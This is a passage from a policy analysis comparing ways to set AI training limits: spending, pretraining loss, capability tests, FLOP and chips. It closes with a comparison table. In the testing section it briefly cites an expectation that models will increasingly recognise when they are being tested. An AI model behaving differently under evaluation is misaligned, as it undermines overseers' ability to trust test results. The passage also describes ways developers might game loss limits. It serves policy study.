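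The rule also misses narrow models. At the same price, the 10²³ FLOP in Biden's threshold for biological models costs about $144,000. The sample wording would exclude such a model no matter how much was spent on it, because the wording covers only research aimed at broad abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need updating less often than a FLOP threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That seems right for the leading companies, but companies below the spending threshold will still be able to build stronger models each year as training gets cheaper.

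They don't insist on a purely financial trigger, and suggest that crossing a model threshold could impose duties on the whole company. California's SB 53 already combines FLOP and revenue.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the correct one:

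loss = − average of ln(probability given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

Better models have lower losses. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for loss as a shared measure across developers. He published OpenAI's own figures and proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, which developers would agree not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects major new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68–0.70.

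Loss reflects both better pretraining methods and more compute, while FLOP measures only compute. An efficient model trained below 10²⁶ FLOP would still have a low loss. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a reaction reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and called loss a better basis than compute alone.

Replying in December, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected that it ignores RL. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that 22-point gap, which equals more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace, came from RL. Don't Worry About the Vase notes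 that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's pretraining almost three years later. A limit at GPT-4's loss would hardly have constrained most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly a limit on loss would become outdated. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its loss and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point rate for the best open-weight models (uncertainty range 35–75%). A limit on loss might therefore at most halve the pace of progress. Closed models may behave differently, especially if a limit pushed their developers towards RL.

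Companies are also hard to compare because each divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and makes its models look closer to any limit. Ivanov adjusted for this, so the problem can be solved with a shared dataset and an agreed formula.

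Manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might struggle to catch subtler ones, such as training for a different objective. The three also expect companies to keep discovering better methods while the limit holds and to use them all at once when it ends. They still support the proposal, preferably with limits on research into pretraining methods.

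### Testing the models directly

The other units are all proxies for what a model can do, and a law could use test scores instead. A threshold of 135 on Epoch AI's index would cover gpt-oss-120b but not Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, while the EU's FLOP threshold does the opposite. Test scores also reflect gains from RL and distillation.

However, a score depends on test conditions. AISI found that a larger token budget can raise it considerably, so a law would have to fix the budget. A general index would also miss a specialised biological model, and tests become obsolete as models approach full marks.

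Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that timing is another problem, because dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also warn that if finding a danger triggers legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. A FLOP threshold avoids that incentive because the developer has to run the tests regardless of the results. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make good results less reassuring.

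Some judgements also require access that few outsiders have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Limits based on judgements like these would give officials wide discretion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes limits based on assessed risk as ideal if run well, but easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse or mishandle.

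Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using tests to update a FLOP threshold instead of replacing it. Whenever a model matched the performance of earlier models on a broad set of tests with fewer training FLOP, regulators could lower the threshold, leaving a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. For example, if a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP matched last year's leading model, which used 10²⁶, the threshold would move down towards 2 × 10²⁵. Developers would still know before training whether the rule applied to them.

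### Seven units compared

The ageing rates for FLOP and megawatts come from the previous section. A limit on the number of chips at a site loosens as methods improve and runs get longer, but not as chips become more efficient, so its ageing rate is about 8-fold a year (6 × 1.4).

| Unit | Measurability | Ways to avoid it | Link to capability | Ageing of a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Developer's records, within about 30% under EU rules | Better methods, distillation, uncounted steps | Good within a generation, weak across generations | Loosens 6-fold a year |
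| Site megawatts | Meters, permits, satellite images | Longer runs, several small sites | Shows a site's capacity, not its models | Loosens 12-fold a year |
| Chips at a site, in H100-equivalents | Chip register and inspections | Longer runs, several small sites, unregistered chips | Shows a site's capacity, not its models | Loosens 8-fold a year |
| GPU-hours by purpose | Company logs and audits, with an estimated 6% error | Mislabelled projects, outside computing | Follows the pace of research, not any one model | A fixed share allows more research as companies add chips |
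| Research spending | Company accounts | Copying others' methods cheaply | Finds the leaders, misses cheap or narrow models | Slow for leaders, but companies below it grow more capable |
| Pretraining loss | Shared test data and access to the model | More RL, manipulated training | Good for pretraining, misses RL and extra run-time computing | Open models at a fixed loss improved about half as fast as the best |
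| Capability tests | Testers with access to the model | Not looking for dangers, models that recognise tests | Most direct, but only for the dangers tested | Needs new tests as models master the old ones |
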